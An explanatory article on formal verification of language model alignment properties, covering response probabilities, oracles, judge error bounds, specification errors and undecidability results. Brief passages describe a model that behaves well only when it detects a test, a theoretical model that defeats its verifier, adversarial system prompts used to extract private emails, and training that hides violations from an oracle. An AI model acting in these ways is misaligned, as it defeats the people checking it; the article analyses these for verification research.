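# Formal verification of whether a foundation model's behaviour meets semantic alignment properties

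## What it means to verify a language model's behaviour

Formal verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive computation, that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers developed it for chips and software, and its best-known successes include the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Researchers now want something similar for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Most of the work concerns language models, and much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

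Most of the properties to be verified are semantic. They concern what a response means or what a system does, rather than how its text or code looks. Engineers know how to prove that a program never divides by zero. It takes some work to state a similar-sounding property, that a model never gives away private information, precisely enough to prove.

### From a prompt to a response

A language model operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a comma. Its vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model runs one computation through its network, called a forward pass, and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generation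 stops when the software picks a special end-of-response token or the text reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has 0.2 given the first, and the end-of-response token has 0.1 after that, the complete response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, which presents a verifier for language models, write this for a prompt $p$ and a response $s$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ as

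$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $P_M$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities. All the randomness sits in the picking. The weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same from one run to the next, so a given prompt has one definite response distribution: a probability for every possible response. That is the object a verifier can reason about. It does depend on how the software picks. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick (at temperature 1 the software uses them as they come), and *Imprompt* (2026), a proposal for a prompt-programming language, accordingly treats the model and the decoding policy as jointly determining the distribution.

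These probabilities measure how often the model will produce a string, not how confident it is that the string is true. Judging whether the string is true or harmless requires a separate method. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. After "A computer is not an", the model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, although the resulting sentence is true, because dozens of other words would fit equally well and share the probability. After "A computer is an", the probability of "airplane" drops to about 0.00003. Rescaling both numbers by the rough count of plausible alternatives gives 0.58 and 0.001, which are much closer to what a reader would expect.

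### Proof and testing in ordinary software

The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, starts with a method called `Abs` that takes an integer $x$ and returns its absolute value $y$. The programmer adds one line, `ensures 0 <= y`, which means the result must never be negative. Dafny then proves the line holds for every integer, without running the method.

Another method in the tutorial takes $x$ and $y$ and returns their sum and their difference, with the stated guarantee that the difference is smaller than $x$ and the sum is larger. Dafny correctly rejects it because $y$ might be negative. Once the programmer adds the condition that $y$ is positive, the proof succeeds. A specification, the precise statement of the property to check, therefore has to cover the inputs as well as the output. Conditions on the input are easy to forget when the input is anything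 a person might type.

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results, but an incorrect program can still pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrived example in which the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, and the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3. A program that just checks whether its input equals 3 would pass, even though it rejects every other prime.

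In red-teaming, the standard way of probing language models, people or other programs search for prompts that produce bad behaviour. One leaked private address disproves the claim that a model never leaks them, but a search that finds no leaks mostly reflects how well the testers searched. Wadhwa and colleagues stress that, with language models, testers also see only a few of the possible responses to each prompt they try. If a prompt draws out a private address once in 10,000 replies, a tester who samples 100 replies will miss it about 99% of the time, but a service that receives the prompt a million times will leak the address about 100 times.

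A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can certify every true claim of the kind it handles. Wilf and colleagues define both properties using sets. If $Y$ is the set of programs that meet the specification and $Z$ is the set the verifier accepts, soundness means $Z \subseteq Y$ and completeness means $Y \subseteq Z$. The test for primes above is unsound. Verus, a verifier for Rust, is sound as long as the software it relies on has no errors, but it is incomplete, so it rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds hints to the proof. Incompleteness means extra work for the programmer, while unsoundness means that a certified program may not meet its specification.

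The labour needed to verify ordinary code is falling fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees are limited to those 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is progress on verifying software with Claude's help, not on verifying Claude, which is an enormous array of numbers that nobody wrote rather than a set of loops and branches that a proof can follow step by step.

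### The oracle and the satisfaction probability

Verifying text requires a counterpart to `ensures 0 <= y`. Wadhwa and colleagues use an oracle, a fixed procedure that reads a complete response and returns true or false. It can be a string search, a code analyser, a trained classifier or another language model, as long as the same response always gets the same verdict. How reliable such oracles are is a separate, large question. For privacy, the oracle searches the response for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails. A response that contains any of these addresses violates the property.

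With the oracle $\Phi$ settled, "does the model behave acceptably on prompt $p$?" becomes a question about a number. Add up the probabilities of all complete responses that satisfy the oracle:

$$P(p) = \sum_{s \in C} \mu_p(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \models \Phi].$$

Here $C$ is the set of complete responses, and the last factor equals 1 if $s$ satisfies $\Phi$ and 0 otherwise. If a model could give only three replies, a refusal with probability 0.7, an invented address with 0.2 and a listed address with 0.1, then $P(p)$ would be 0.9, because the refusal and the invented address satisfy $\Phi$. Richardson and colleagues apply the same basic idea, probability mass that satisfies a constraint, to logical relations between predictions, such as the requirement that a model treat a sentence and its paraphrase alike.

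In practice, the sum has far too many terms to compute $P(p)$ by listing them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{80}$ sequences of 16 tokens. Some algorithms instead return an interval. Such an algorithm is sound if the true $P(p)$ always lies inside the interval, and incomplete if the interval is sometimes too wide to decide whether the property holds.

### Four claims about private email addresses

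"The model never reveals a private email address" can mean at least four things, and a certificate for one does not cover the next.

1. **One response is acceptable.** This particular reply contains no address from the list.
2. **Responses to one prompt are acceptable with probability at least $t$.** When someone asks for Jane Doe's address in exactly these words, the model produces a listed address in at most one reply in a thousand: $P(p) \ge 0.999$.
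3. **The second claim holds for most prompts from a stated distribution.** Draw a name at random from a directory and a hostile instruction at random from a collection; for at least 99% of the prompts made this way, $P(p) \ge 0.999$.
4. **The second claim holds for every possible prompt.** Whatever anyone types, $P(p) \ge 0.999$.

The first claim takes little compute to check, and an output filter checks it thousands of times a day. A company can also use a filter to establish a version of the fourth claim. If the filter blocks every reply that contains a listed address, the system as a whole satisfies the property for all prompts by construction, though the model itself is unchanged. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, the filter doesn't help once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can leave it out.

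The second claim depends heavily on $t$. A literal "never" requires $t = 1$, which almost no language model satisfies. Standard models compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every address on the list therefore has some tiny probability after every prompt, unless rounding reduces it to zero or the software cuts off unlikely tokens. So the threshold has to be below 1, and no theorem determines its value. In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" when $P(p)$ is at least 0.9. That threshold is fine for a definition but would be alarming as a product policy, because a prompt that draws out a real person's address in one reply out of ten would still count as safe.

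The third claim adds a prompt distribution, a stated random process that generates the prompts. For privacy, Wadhwa and colleagues pair each of 50 requests for an Enron address with 100 to 200 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that they designed to overcome the model's restraint. Since a verifier examines only a sample of the pairs, the result holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The claim is weaker against attackers, who do not draw their prompts at random. If 1% of prompts drawn from the distribution cause a leak, an attacker can search for those prompts and use only them.

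As it stands, the fourth claim is false for any useful model. If a prompt contains a listed address and asks the model to repeat it, a competent model will comply. The oracle then finds the address in the reply and the property fails, even though nobody has learned anything. The remedy, as in the Dafny tutorial, is to add a condition on the inputs, so that the claim covers only prompts that do not already contain the address. Verifiers for older kinds of neural network do prove statements of this form, that all inputs meeting one condition yield outputs meeting another. Wadhwa and colleagues object that those tools assume a network with one definite output per input, whereas a language model makes a long chain of random choices.

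What a verifier can establish also depends on what it can see.

| Claim | Queries only | Next-token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Settles it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| One prompt | Estimate from repeated sampling | Sound bounds | Sound bounds |
| Most prompts from a distribution | Estimate from sampled prompts and sampled replies | Sound bounds for each sampled prompt, statistics across prompts | The same |
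| Every prompt | Can refute it, cannot prove it | Proof only if the set of prompts is small enough to go through | The general route to a proof |

Anyone who holds the weights can compute the next-token probabilities, so developers and users of open-weight models can use all three columns. Outsiders who study a commercial model can often use only the first. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that requests to GPT-5 series models got an error that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another post, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both are users' reports about models that OpenAI has since superseded, but they show how an outside auditor may have only estimates where the developer could have computed bounds.

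### Specification, intention and unchecked conditions

Suppose a verifier correctly certifies the second claim, so the output meets the specification. Two questions remain open, and discussions of verified AI often omit them.

One question is whether the specification matches the intention. A version of the `Abs` method that always returns 0 satisfies `ensures 0 <= y`, as the correct version does. Dafny's tutorial fixes this by adding two lines that leave the absolute value as the only possible answer. Nobody has an equally complete specification for privacy. A search for the exact email addresses on a list would miss "jane dot doe at enron dot com", a home address, or the email address of somebody who is not on the list. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that established verification methods are built to show that code meets a specification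 and have limited means of assessing the specification itself. *Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly notes that the classical theory takes the specification as given and trusted, whereas with language models, trust in both the specification and the evaluator has to be established first.

Verification also leaves open whether a result holds under conditions that nobody checked. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their certificate applies to specific weights and prompts, at temperature 1 and up to a maximum length. In the privacy test the maximum is 16 tokens, so the certificate does not cover an address that the model gives after a polite opening sentence. Further training changes the weights, so the certificate no longer applies. The proofs about the 123 libraries have similar limits, but an engineer can check whether a file is under 64 MB. The conditions under which people use a language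 model are much harder to specify, since they include everything earlier in the conversation. They may also include signs that the conversation is a test, and a model whose behaviour depends on such signs could pass every check and still act differently in use.

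## Turning a requirement about meaning into a specification

A computer cannot check the requirement "not harmful" as it stands. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. Every evaluation therefore has to use an oracle to judge outputs instead, and any guarantee holds only relative to the oracle's judgments.

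### Oracles that read one response

A string match is the easiest oracle to understand. In a worked example, Wadhwa and colleagues consider a model that replies with shell commands and count a reply as a violation if it contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. If the software looks for the bare letters, it will flag a reply that contains the word "format" and pass `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the current directory.

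A static analyser examines the structure of code without running it. To detect insecure C and C++ code, the same researchers use 26 text patterns and 38 queries over the parsed program, which look for known unsafe practices, such as copying data into a buffer without checking its length. Such a query can flag a suspicious copy but may miss a check ten lines earlier that made the copy harmless.

Toxicity has no comparable list of patterns, so they use Detoxify, a neural network trained to score text for toxicity, and count a score of 0.5 or more as a violation. A language model used as a judge is more flexible still, because it can apply rules that nobody could write as patterns, such as a ban on helping someone stalk a former partner. It reads the response along with a rule in ordinary English and gives a verdict, which is repeatable if the software always picks the judge's most probable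 answer. However, nobody can predict which responses a judge will pass, and a response can contain text that sways the verdict.

### Violations that no later text can undo

Some requirements can fail before a response is finished, and no later text can undo the failure. For example, a ban on the command `rm -rf /home` is violated as soon as the command appears in a reply. Verification researchers call such a requirement a safety property. The term is technical and covers a ban on semicolons as well as a ban on threats. Safety properties are useful because a filter can stop the text at the first violation, and a verifier can discard every continuation of an opening that violates the requirement without examining any of them.

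Whether an oracle has this form depends on how it is defined. A toxicity score can fall as the text goes on, for example when a reply opens with a slur and then explains why the word is offensive. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this by counting a response as toxic if any opening part of it scores 0.5 or more. The violation then persists by definition, but the requirement has changed, and a reply that quotes a slur to explain it now counts as toxic. They assume that a match for insecure code persists, but they check for email addresses only in complete responses. One reason to wait is that an address at the end of an unfinished reply can still change, as when ".com" becomes ".community".

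For many requirements, the verifier has to follow each response to its end. A model can satisfy "warn the user about side effects" in its last sentence, so no unfinished reply violates that requirement. Similarly, a verifier can't judge whether generated code will compile from an unfinished program, which rarely compiles even when the finished one does.

### Comparing two responses

Fairness raises a different difficulty, because no single response violates it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a relation between two inputs to a network $f$. If $x$ and $x'$ differ in a sensitive feature $i$, such as sex or race, and agree on everything else, the outputs must be the same:

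$$x_i \neq x_i' \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{j \neq i} x_j = x_j' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x) = f(x').$$

A counterexample is a pair of inputs. The language-model version requires the same answer when only the name of a group changes.

That version requires several decisions that are not visible in the formula. Responses are random, so the claim has to compare probabilities, for example by requiring that the chance of recommending a loan differ by at most two percentage points between groups. Changing a group name in a sentence may also mean changing pronouns and first names, so someone has to decide which edits count as changing "only" the group. Sometimes the answer should change, because a host who asks what to cook for a Hindu guest needs different advice from one who asks about a Muslim guest. A model can also satisfy the property while treating everyone equally badly or discriminating by postcode.

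### Rules about order, and mistakes in translating them

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a formula can describe a sequence of events. Rules for agents often take this form, and model checkers can also apply it to generated text. A typical rule is that an agent must log in before it reads any data. Two candidate formulas are

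$$\neg\,\mathit{read}\;\,\mathsf{W}\;\,\mathit{login} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{read} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{login}.$$

The formula on the left means that no read happens until a login does, and none ever happens if there is no login. The one on the right means that if a read happens, a login also happens at some point, possibly after the read. An agent that reads the data and then logs in therefore satisfies it but breaks the rule. Both formulas are grammatical and accept the ordinary sequence of logging in and then reading, so a quick test would not tell them apart.

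Language models can now write such formulas from plain English, but their mistakes tend to be in meaning rather than grammar. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that leading models produce grammatical temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time but still make errors of meaning. In the Planetarium benchmark, a model translates descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language, and a program checks whether each translation is equivalent to a reference answer. GPT-4o's translations were valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, so about three out of four valid translations described the wrong problem. The best fine-tuned model was correct 34.2% of the time.

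These percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do with a privacy policy, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and planning problems are not safety rules. The gap between syntactic and semantic correctness matters more than its size on one benchmark, because a parser catches a malformed formula but not a well-formed one with the wrong meaning. The model checker can then report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. Dantas and colleagues describe two remedies, asking the user about ambiguous wording or splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce the errors, but they found no study that got the rate of wrong meanings below 10% in open-ended domains.

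### Neural networks inside the specification

For requirements about perception, translation into logic fails in a more basic way. Xie and colleagues consider a network $f$ that steers a car from camera images and must slow down when a stop sign appears. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. As they point out, anyone who could would not need machine learning to detect one. So they train another network, $g$, to recognise stop signs, and state the property as

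$$g(x) = \text{"yes"} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{"decelerate"}.$$

Both networks are mathematical functions, so a verifier can try to prove the statement for every possible image, realistic or not. A third network could limit the claim to realistic images by recognising those that resemble the training data.

The weakness is that if $g$ fails to recognise a sign half covered in snow, the statement is true for that image whatever the car does. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same images. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. The same advice applies when a model judge comes from the same family as the model under test.

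Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use a similar idea to ask whether an image classifier gives its answer for the right reasons. They rely on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that turns both images and text into vectors in the same space. The closer an image's vector is in direction to the vector for "wheels", the more strongly the image counts as containing wheels. Their specification language can then express the requirement that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears:

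$$\mathit{predict}(\text{truck}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

Analysing CLIP's image network together with the classifier would take too much computation, so Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's and do the comparison in CLIP's vector space. A proof of the property therefore depends on how CLIP represents a wheel and on how accurate the map is. Neither is formally verified, but they check statistically that the concept scores make sense to people.

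### How often judges are wrong

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five open guardrail models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four public safety benchmarks. Companies use judges of this kind to block unsafe replies. With standard fine-tuning at its best settings, the judges disagreed with the benchmark labels on 8% to 15% of test examples.

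These error rates measure disagreement with recorded labels, some of which are wrong or contestable, so they only approximate how often a judge differs from a careful person. They also combine missed violations with false alarms. On a benchmark where half of the examples are unsafe, a 14% error rate could mean that the judge misses 28% of violations and raises no false alarms, or that it catches every violation but flags 28% of the harmless replies.

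A test error is only an estimate, and Lamb and colleagues set out to replace it with a guarantee. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. A judge that has memorised its training labels will do well on them, and this proves nothing. But memorising takes space. If a very short file can record everything that training changed, the judge cannot have memorised many labels, so its training error must be close to its true error. In one standard form, which they show to be equivalent to theirs, the bound is

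$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat r \,\|\, R) \;\le\; \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the judge's error rate on $n$ labelled training examples, $R$ is its true error rate, and $K$ is the length in bits of the file that records the fine-tuning, plus a small overhead. The function $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. With $\beta = 0.05$, the inequality holds with 95% confidence, and the largest $R$ that satisfies it is the certified bound.

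Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of the file. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with limited compute, adds small matrices to the model's weights. On BeaverTails, the largest of the benchmarks, recording those matrices takes at least 0.8 million bits, or about 2.7 bits for each of the 300,567 examples. A safe-or-unsafe label needs only one bit, so the file could store every label, and the bound is a useless 100%. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer and stores each in two bits. For a 32-layer version of Llama Guard, the numbers and their common scale fit into 80 bits.

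| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

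The ranges cover the five models. On BeaverTails, each bound is within two percentage points of the measured error. On Egida, the bounds are two to three times the measured error. On both datasets, the guarantee applies to a somewhat worse judge than the one standard fine-tuning produces. Even the best bound, 16.9%, is far too high to certify that a model misbehaves at most once in a thousand replies.

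The guarantee also requires the labelled examples to be independent draws from the distribution that the judge will face in use, with the same generating model, decoding settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts. That mix may include jailbreaks, as Egida's does, but it must not shift once attackers learn how the judge behaves. The choice of guardrail model must not depend on the labelled sample, and Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the benchmarks were in the models' training data. The theory also treats every label as correct, so a judge that accurately learns a mistaken labelling policy still gets an excellent certificate.

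A simpler way to get a guarantee is to hold back some labelled examples and test the finished judge on them. If it errs on 14% of 1,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below $0.14 + \sqrt{\ln 20 / 2000} \approx 17.9\%$ with 95% confidence, however complicated the judge is. Lamb and colleagues found that bounds of this sort became tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds once they held back about 10% of the examples on the two small benchmarks, or about 1% on Aegis. PAC-Bayes is most useful when labels are so scarce that all of them are needed for training.

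### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose that an oracle flags a fraction $q$ of a model's replies, and that the fraction of replies that really are violations is $p$. If the oracle misses a share $m$ of the violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable replies, then $q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, and so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

With $q = 1\%$, $m = 20\%$ and $f = 0$, the true rate is $0.01/0.8 = 1.25\%$, a modest correction to $q$. When violations are rare, small changes in the false-alarm rate change the result more. With $f = 0.5\%$ the true rate drops to 0.63%, and with $f = 1\%$ it is zero, because false alarms account for every flag. Setting $f$ to zero therefore gives a cautious upper limit on violations, $q/(1-m)$.

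The answer then depends entirely on $m$, and an average value of $m$ can mislead badly. Suppose that in a benchmark for leaked email addresses, 95% of the leaks give the address in the usual format, and the oracle misses 16% of these. The other 5% spell the address out, as in "jane dot doe", and the oracle misses 96% of them. The average miss rate is 20%. But on a prompt that asks the model to spell addresses out, $m$ is close to 96%, so a flagged rate of 1% means a true rate of about 25%. A plain string match would flag nothing on such a prompt whatever the model did, so the formula would give 0/0.

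Attackers look for such prompts on purpose, but training can have a similar effect without them. Suppose a model produces 100 violations on a test set and the oracle catches 80. The developer trains the model against the oracle until only 8 of those 80 remain, while the 20 that the oracle missed are unchanged. Using the old miss rate of 20%, the developer would estimate that 10 violations are left. There are actually 28, and the oracle now misses 71% of them. A tighter bound on $q$ does not correct this error. Measuring how far $m$ has moved requires new human labels on the trained model's replies.

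### Whether a set of principles has a consistent reading

So far the requirement has been clear enough, and the difficulty has been recognising violations. But written principles for AI systems are often ambiguous. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks how hard it is to determine whether an ambiguous set of directives has any consistent reading.

Young's example has three principles with two possible meanings each. "Be helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" means either not sharing data externally or not recording conversations. Two constraints limit how these meanings can be combined. If being helpful means providing what users request, protecting privacy cannot mean not recording conversations,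 since good replies depend on the conversation history. If being honest means correcting misconceptions, being helpful must mean serving users' best interests, since they may not have asked for the correction.

Three principles with two readings each give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. If "helpful" means serving best interests, all four combinations of the other two principles' readings satisfy both constraints. If it means providing what users request, "honest" has to mean not stating falsehoods and "privacy" has to mean not sharing data, which leaves one combination. Five of the eight combinations therefore satisfy both constraints, so the set of principles is consistent.

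With $n$ ambiguous terms there are $2^n$ readings, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm finds solutions quickly in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause mentions three variables. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, true and false become its two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint, so a fast method for finding consistent readings would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is in NP because checking a given reading only requires going through the constraints one by one.

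Young regards constitutional training as a practical instance of the same problem. In this method, which Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and rewrites replies in the light of written principles, and the results then serve as training data. Young concludes that such methods "are not, and cannot be, exercises in verified guarantees", and proposes as a rule of thumb that a system which responds quickly to a complex set of directives cannot have checked them completely.

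The theorem doesn't support that much, because it concerns the worst case, and small cases are easy. A laptop can check eight readings, or a million, very quickly. Each constraint in Young's example links only two terms, and problems with that structure (2-SAT) have a fast algorithm at any size. Young answers that safety depends on the worst case because an adversary will look for it. But the people who write a constitution choose its terms and constraints, and a user's prompt does not change them. They can check consistency once, before training, and take a week if necessary, so a fast reply afterwards is no evidence of a skipped check. A conversation could add conflicting directives, and Young describes jailbreaking as a search for computationally hard cases of this kind, but the paper asserts this link without demonstrating it.

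The comparison with constitutional training is also loose. Young likens a prompt that asks a model to identify whatever in a reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" to a SAT problem with seven terms per clause. Given one reply and one meaning for each word, the prompt requires seven checks and no search. The checks may be hard to get right, but for the same reasons that make any judge unreliable. Constitutional training proves nothing about the resulting model because it relies on a model's fallible judgements, and it would still prove nothing if NP-complete problems turned out to be easy.

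Showing that the principles are consistent also establishes little. The five acceptable readings include one under which the model records conversations and gives users whatever they ask for, and another under which it keeps no record and corrects users who never asked. Whoever wrote the principles presumably meant one of these and would object to the other. Young recognises the problem and defines a stricter test, which principles pass only if all their consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example, the readings disagree on all three terms. Young conjectures that the stricter test is harder to compute, and suggests that a system which finds conflicting readings should stop and ask a person. Whatever one makes of the theorem, the paper's advice on writing principles is sensible. They should overlap as little as possible and take the form of simple if-then rules,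 whose consistency a computer can check quickly.

More rules could narrow the readings down to one, though not necessarily the intended one. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that no finite set of rules can fully capture a concept such as harm. Young treats the truth about what is harmful as a random variable $O$ and the specification as another, $I$, and claims that the information they share is always less than the total uncertainty in the concept, $I(O;I) < H(O)$. Information theory guarantees only "less than or equal to". The inequality is strict exactly when the specification leaves some cases open, which is what Young needed to show. That conclusion may well be true of harm, but Young's proposed study of how often annotators disagree about the same medical and driving dilemmas would be better evidence for it than the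 inequality is.

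## What theory says about which properties can be decided

Suppose a developer has chosen an oracle and accepts its verdicts. A general verifier would then be useful, meaning an algorithm that takes any model and correctly determines whether all its outputs pass. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem rules out such an algorithm for computer programs in general. How much the theorem matters for a particular language model is a separate question, and several recent papers draw conclusions from it, or from related results, that do not follow.

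### Rice's theorem

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which may be partial because the program can run forever on some inputs. Write $\varphi_x$ for the function that program $x$ computes, and let $P$ be a set of such functions, for example those that never output an address from the Enron list. $P$ is non-trivial if some programs compute a function in $P$ and others do not. Rice's theorem is that for every non-trivial $P$, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program $x$ whether $\varphi_x \in P$.

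Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, so it doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines". It does apply to both "never outputs the letters `rm`" and "never outputs anything cruel", even though a string search can reliably check any given output for `rm`. The difficulty would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on which outputs count as cruel or harmful.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program $H$ could always answer it correctly. Someone could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of a program $n$ and uses $H$ to check whether $n$ stops when given its own code. $G$ loops forever if $H$ outputs "stops" and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When $G$ is given its own code, $H$'s output about $G$ is wrong in both cases, so $H$ cannot exist.

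Suppose a program $D$ could decide whether any program keeps Jane Doe's address private. For any program $e$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that silently runs $e$ on $w$ and prints the address if that run stops. The new program leaks the address exactly when $e$ stops on $w$, so $D$ would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument proves the general theorem if the new program behaves like $q$ instead of printing the address, where $q$ is any program such that exactly one of $q$ and a program that never returns anything has the property.

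Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction for a gatekeeper that has to approve programs written by an AI assistant, where the forbidden act is opening a safe. One short example program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. There is no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any ordinary test.

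Some rules are harder to check than others. If a program ever opens the safe, a record of the run proves the violation, but no comparable record can prove compliance for every program that never opens it. Pérez-Acle defines confidentiality as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds. For this rule, no method can confirm all the violations or all the compliant programs. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may still be producing the rest. The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" has the same problem, because there are always more requests to try and an unanswered one may just be slow.

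### Applying the theorem to AI

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume a computable judge $J(i, o)$ that returns true if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. For any proposed verifier meant to decide whether a model always satisfies $J$, they describe a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model returns an output that $J$ rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it returns only outputs that $J$ accepts.

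Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability result concerns arbitrary models. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions. For a single model and a single judge, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the problem is knowing which. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving properties of particular programs, and they routinely do so. Such proofs are much harder for a trained network because it lacks readable structure, but this difficulty is separate from Rice's theorem.

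### Soundness, completeness and speed

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) tries to say more exactly what a verifier must give up. The first version, from March 2026, claimed that no procedure can be sound, general and tractable at once. "General" meant that the result holds over the full input domain, and "tractable" meant running in polynomial time. The argument relied on three barriers: the complexity of verifying networks, the limits of finite evidence, and the fact that different internal goals can produce the same behaviour.

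Taken literally, the claim in the first version is false. A verifier that certifies only networks whose final layer is all zeros, after checking that the constant output is acceptable, is sound, covers every input and runs very fast, but it rejects nearly every good model. The current version, from May 2026, replaces generality with completeness, which this verifier lacks, and relies on two barriers instead of three.

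One barrier is computational. Verification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once without loops. By Rice's theorem, it is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The other barrier is that finitely many observations cannot settle a claim about infinitely many inputs. Agarwal's proof of this assumes the verifier can query the model but not read its weights, so it applies to an outside auditor but not to a developer who computes with the weights.

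Any two of the three properties are achievable together, and Agarwal gives an example of each pair:

- Solvers that search systematically through logical and arithmetic constraints are sound and complete for simple properties of bounded networks, but can take exponential time.
- Methods that push bounds through the layers are sound and fast, but certify only limited regions of inputs.
- A threshold on a reward score is fast and accepts every system that meets it, but it can accept a misaligned system.

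Agarwal puts red-teaming results, benchmark scores and audits of constitutional training in the last group, and sensibly asks developers to state which property they have given up and what their evidence does not cover. Agarwal is less careful about completeness. The paper's main way of "relaxing" it is to restrict the inputs that a certificate covers. That narrows the claim being certified, whereas an incomplete verifier fails to prove some true claims.

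The paper's experiment has a related problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation, a fast method that carries ranges of values through the layers, certified up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. For the whole region, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002, and Agarwal presents this as the gap the theorem guarantees.

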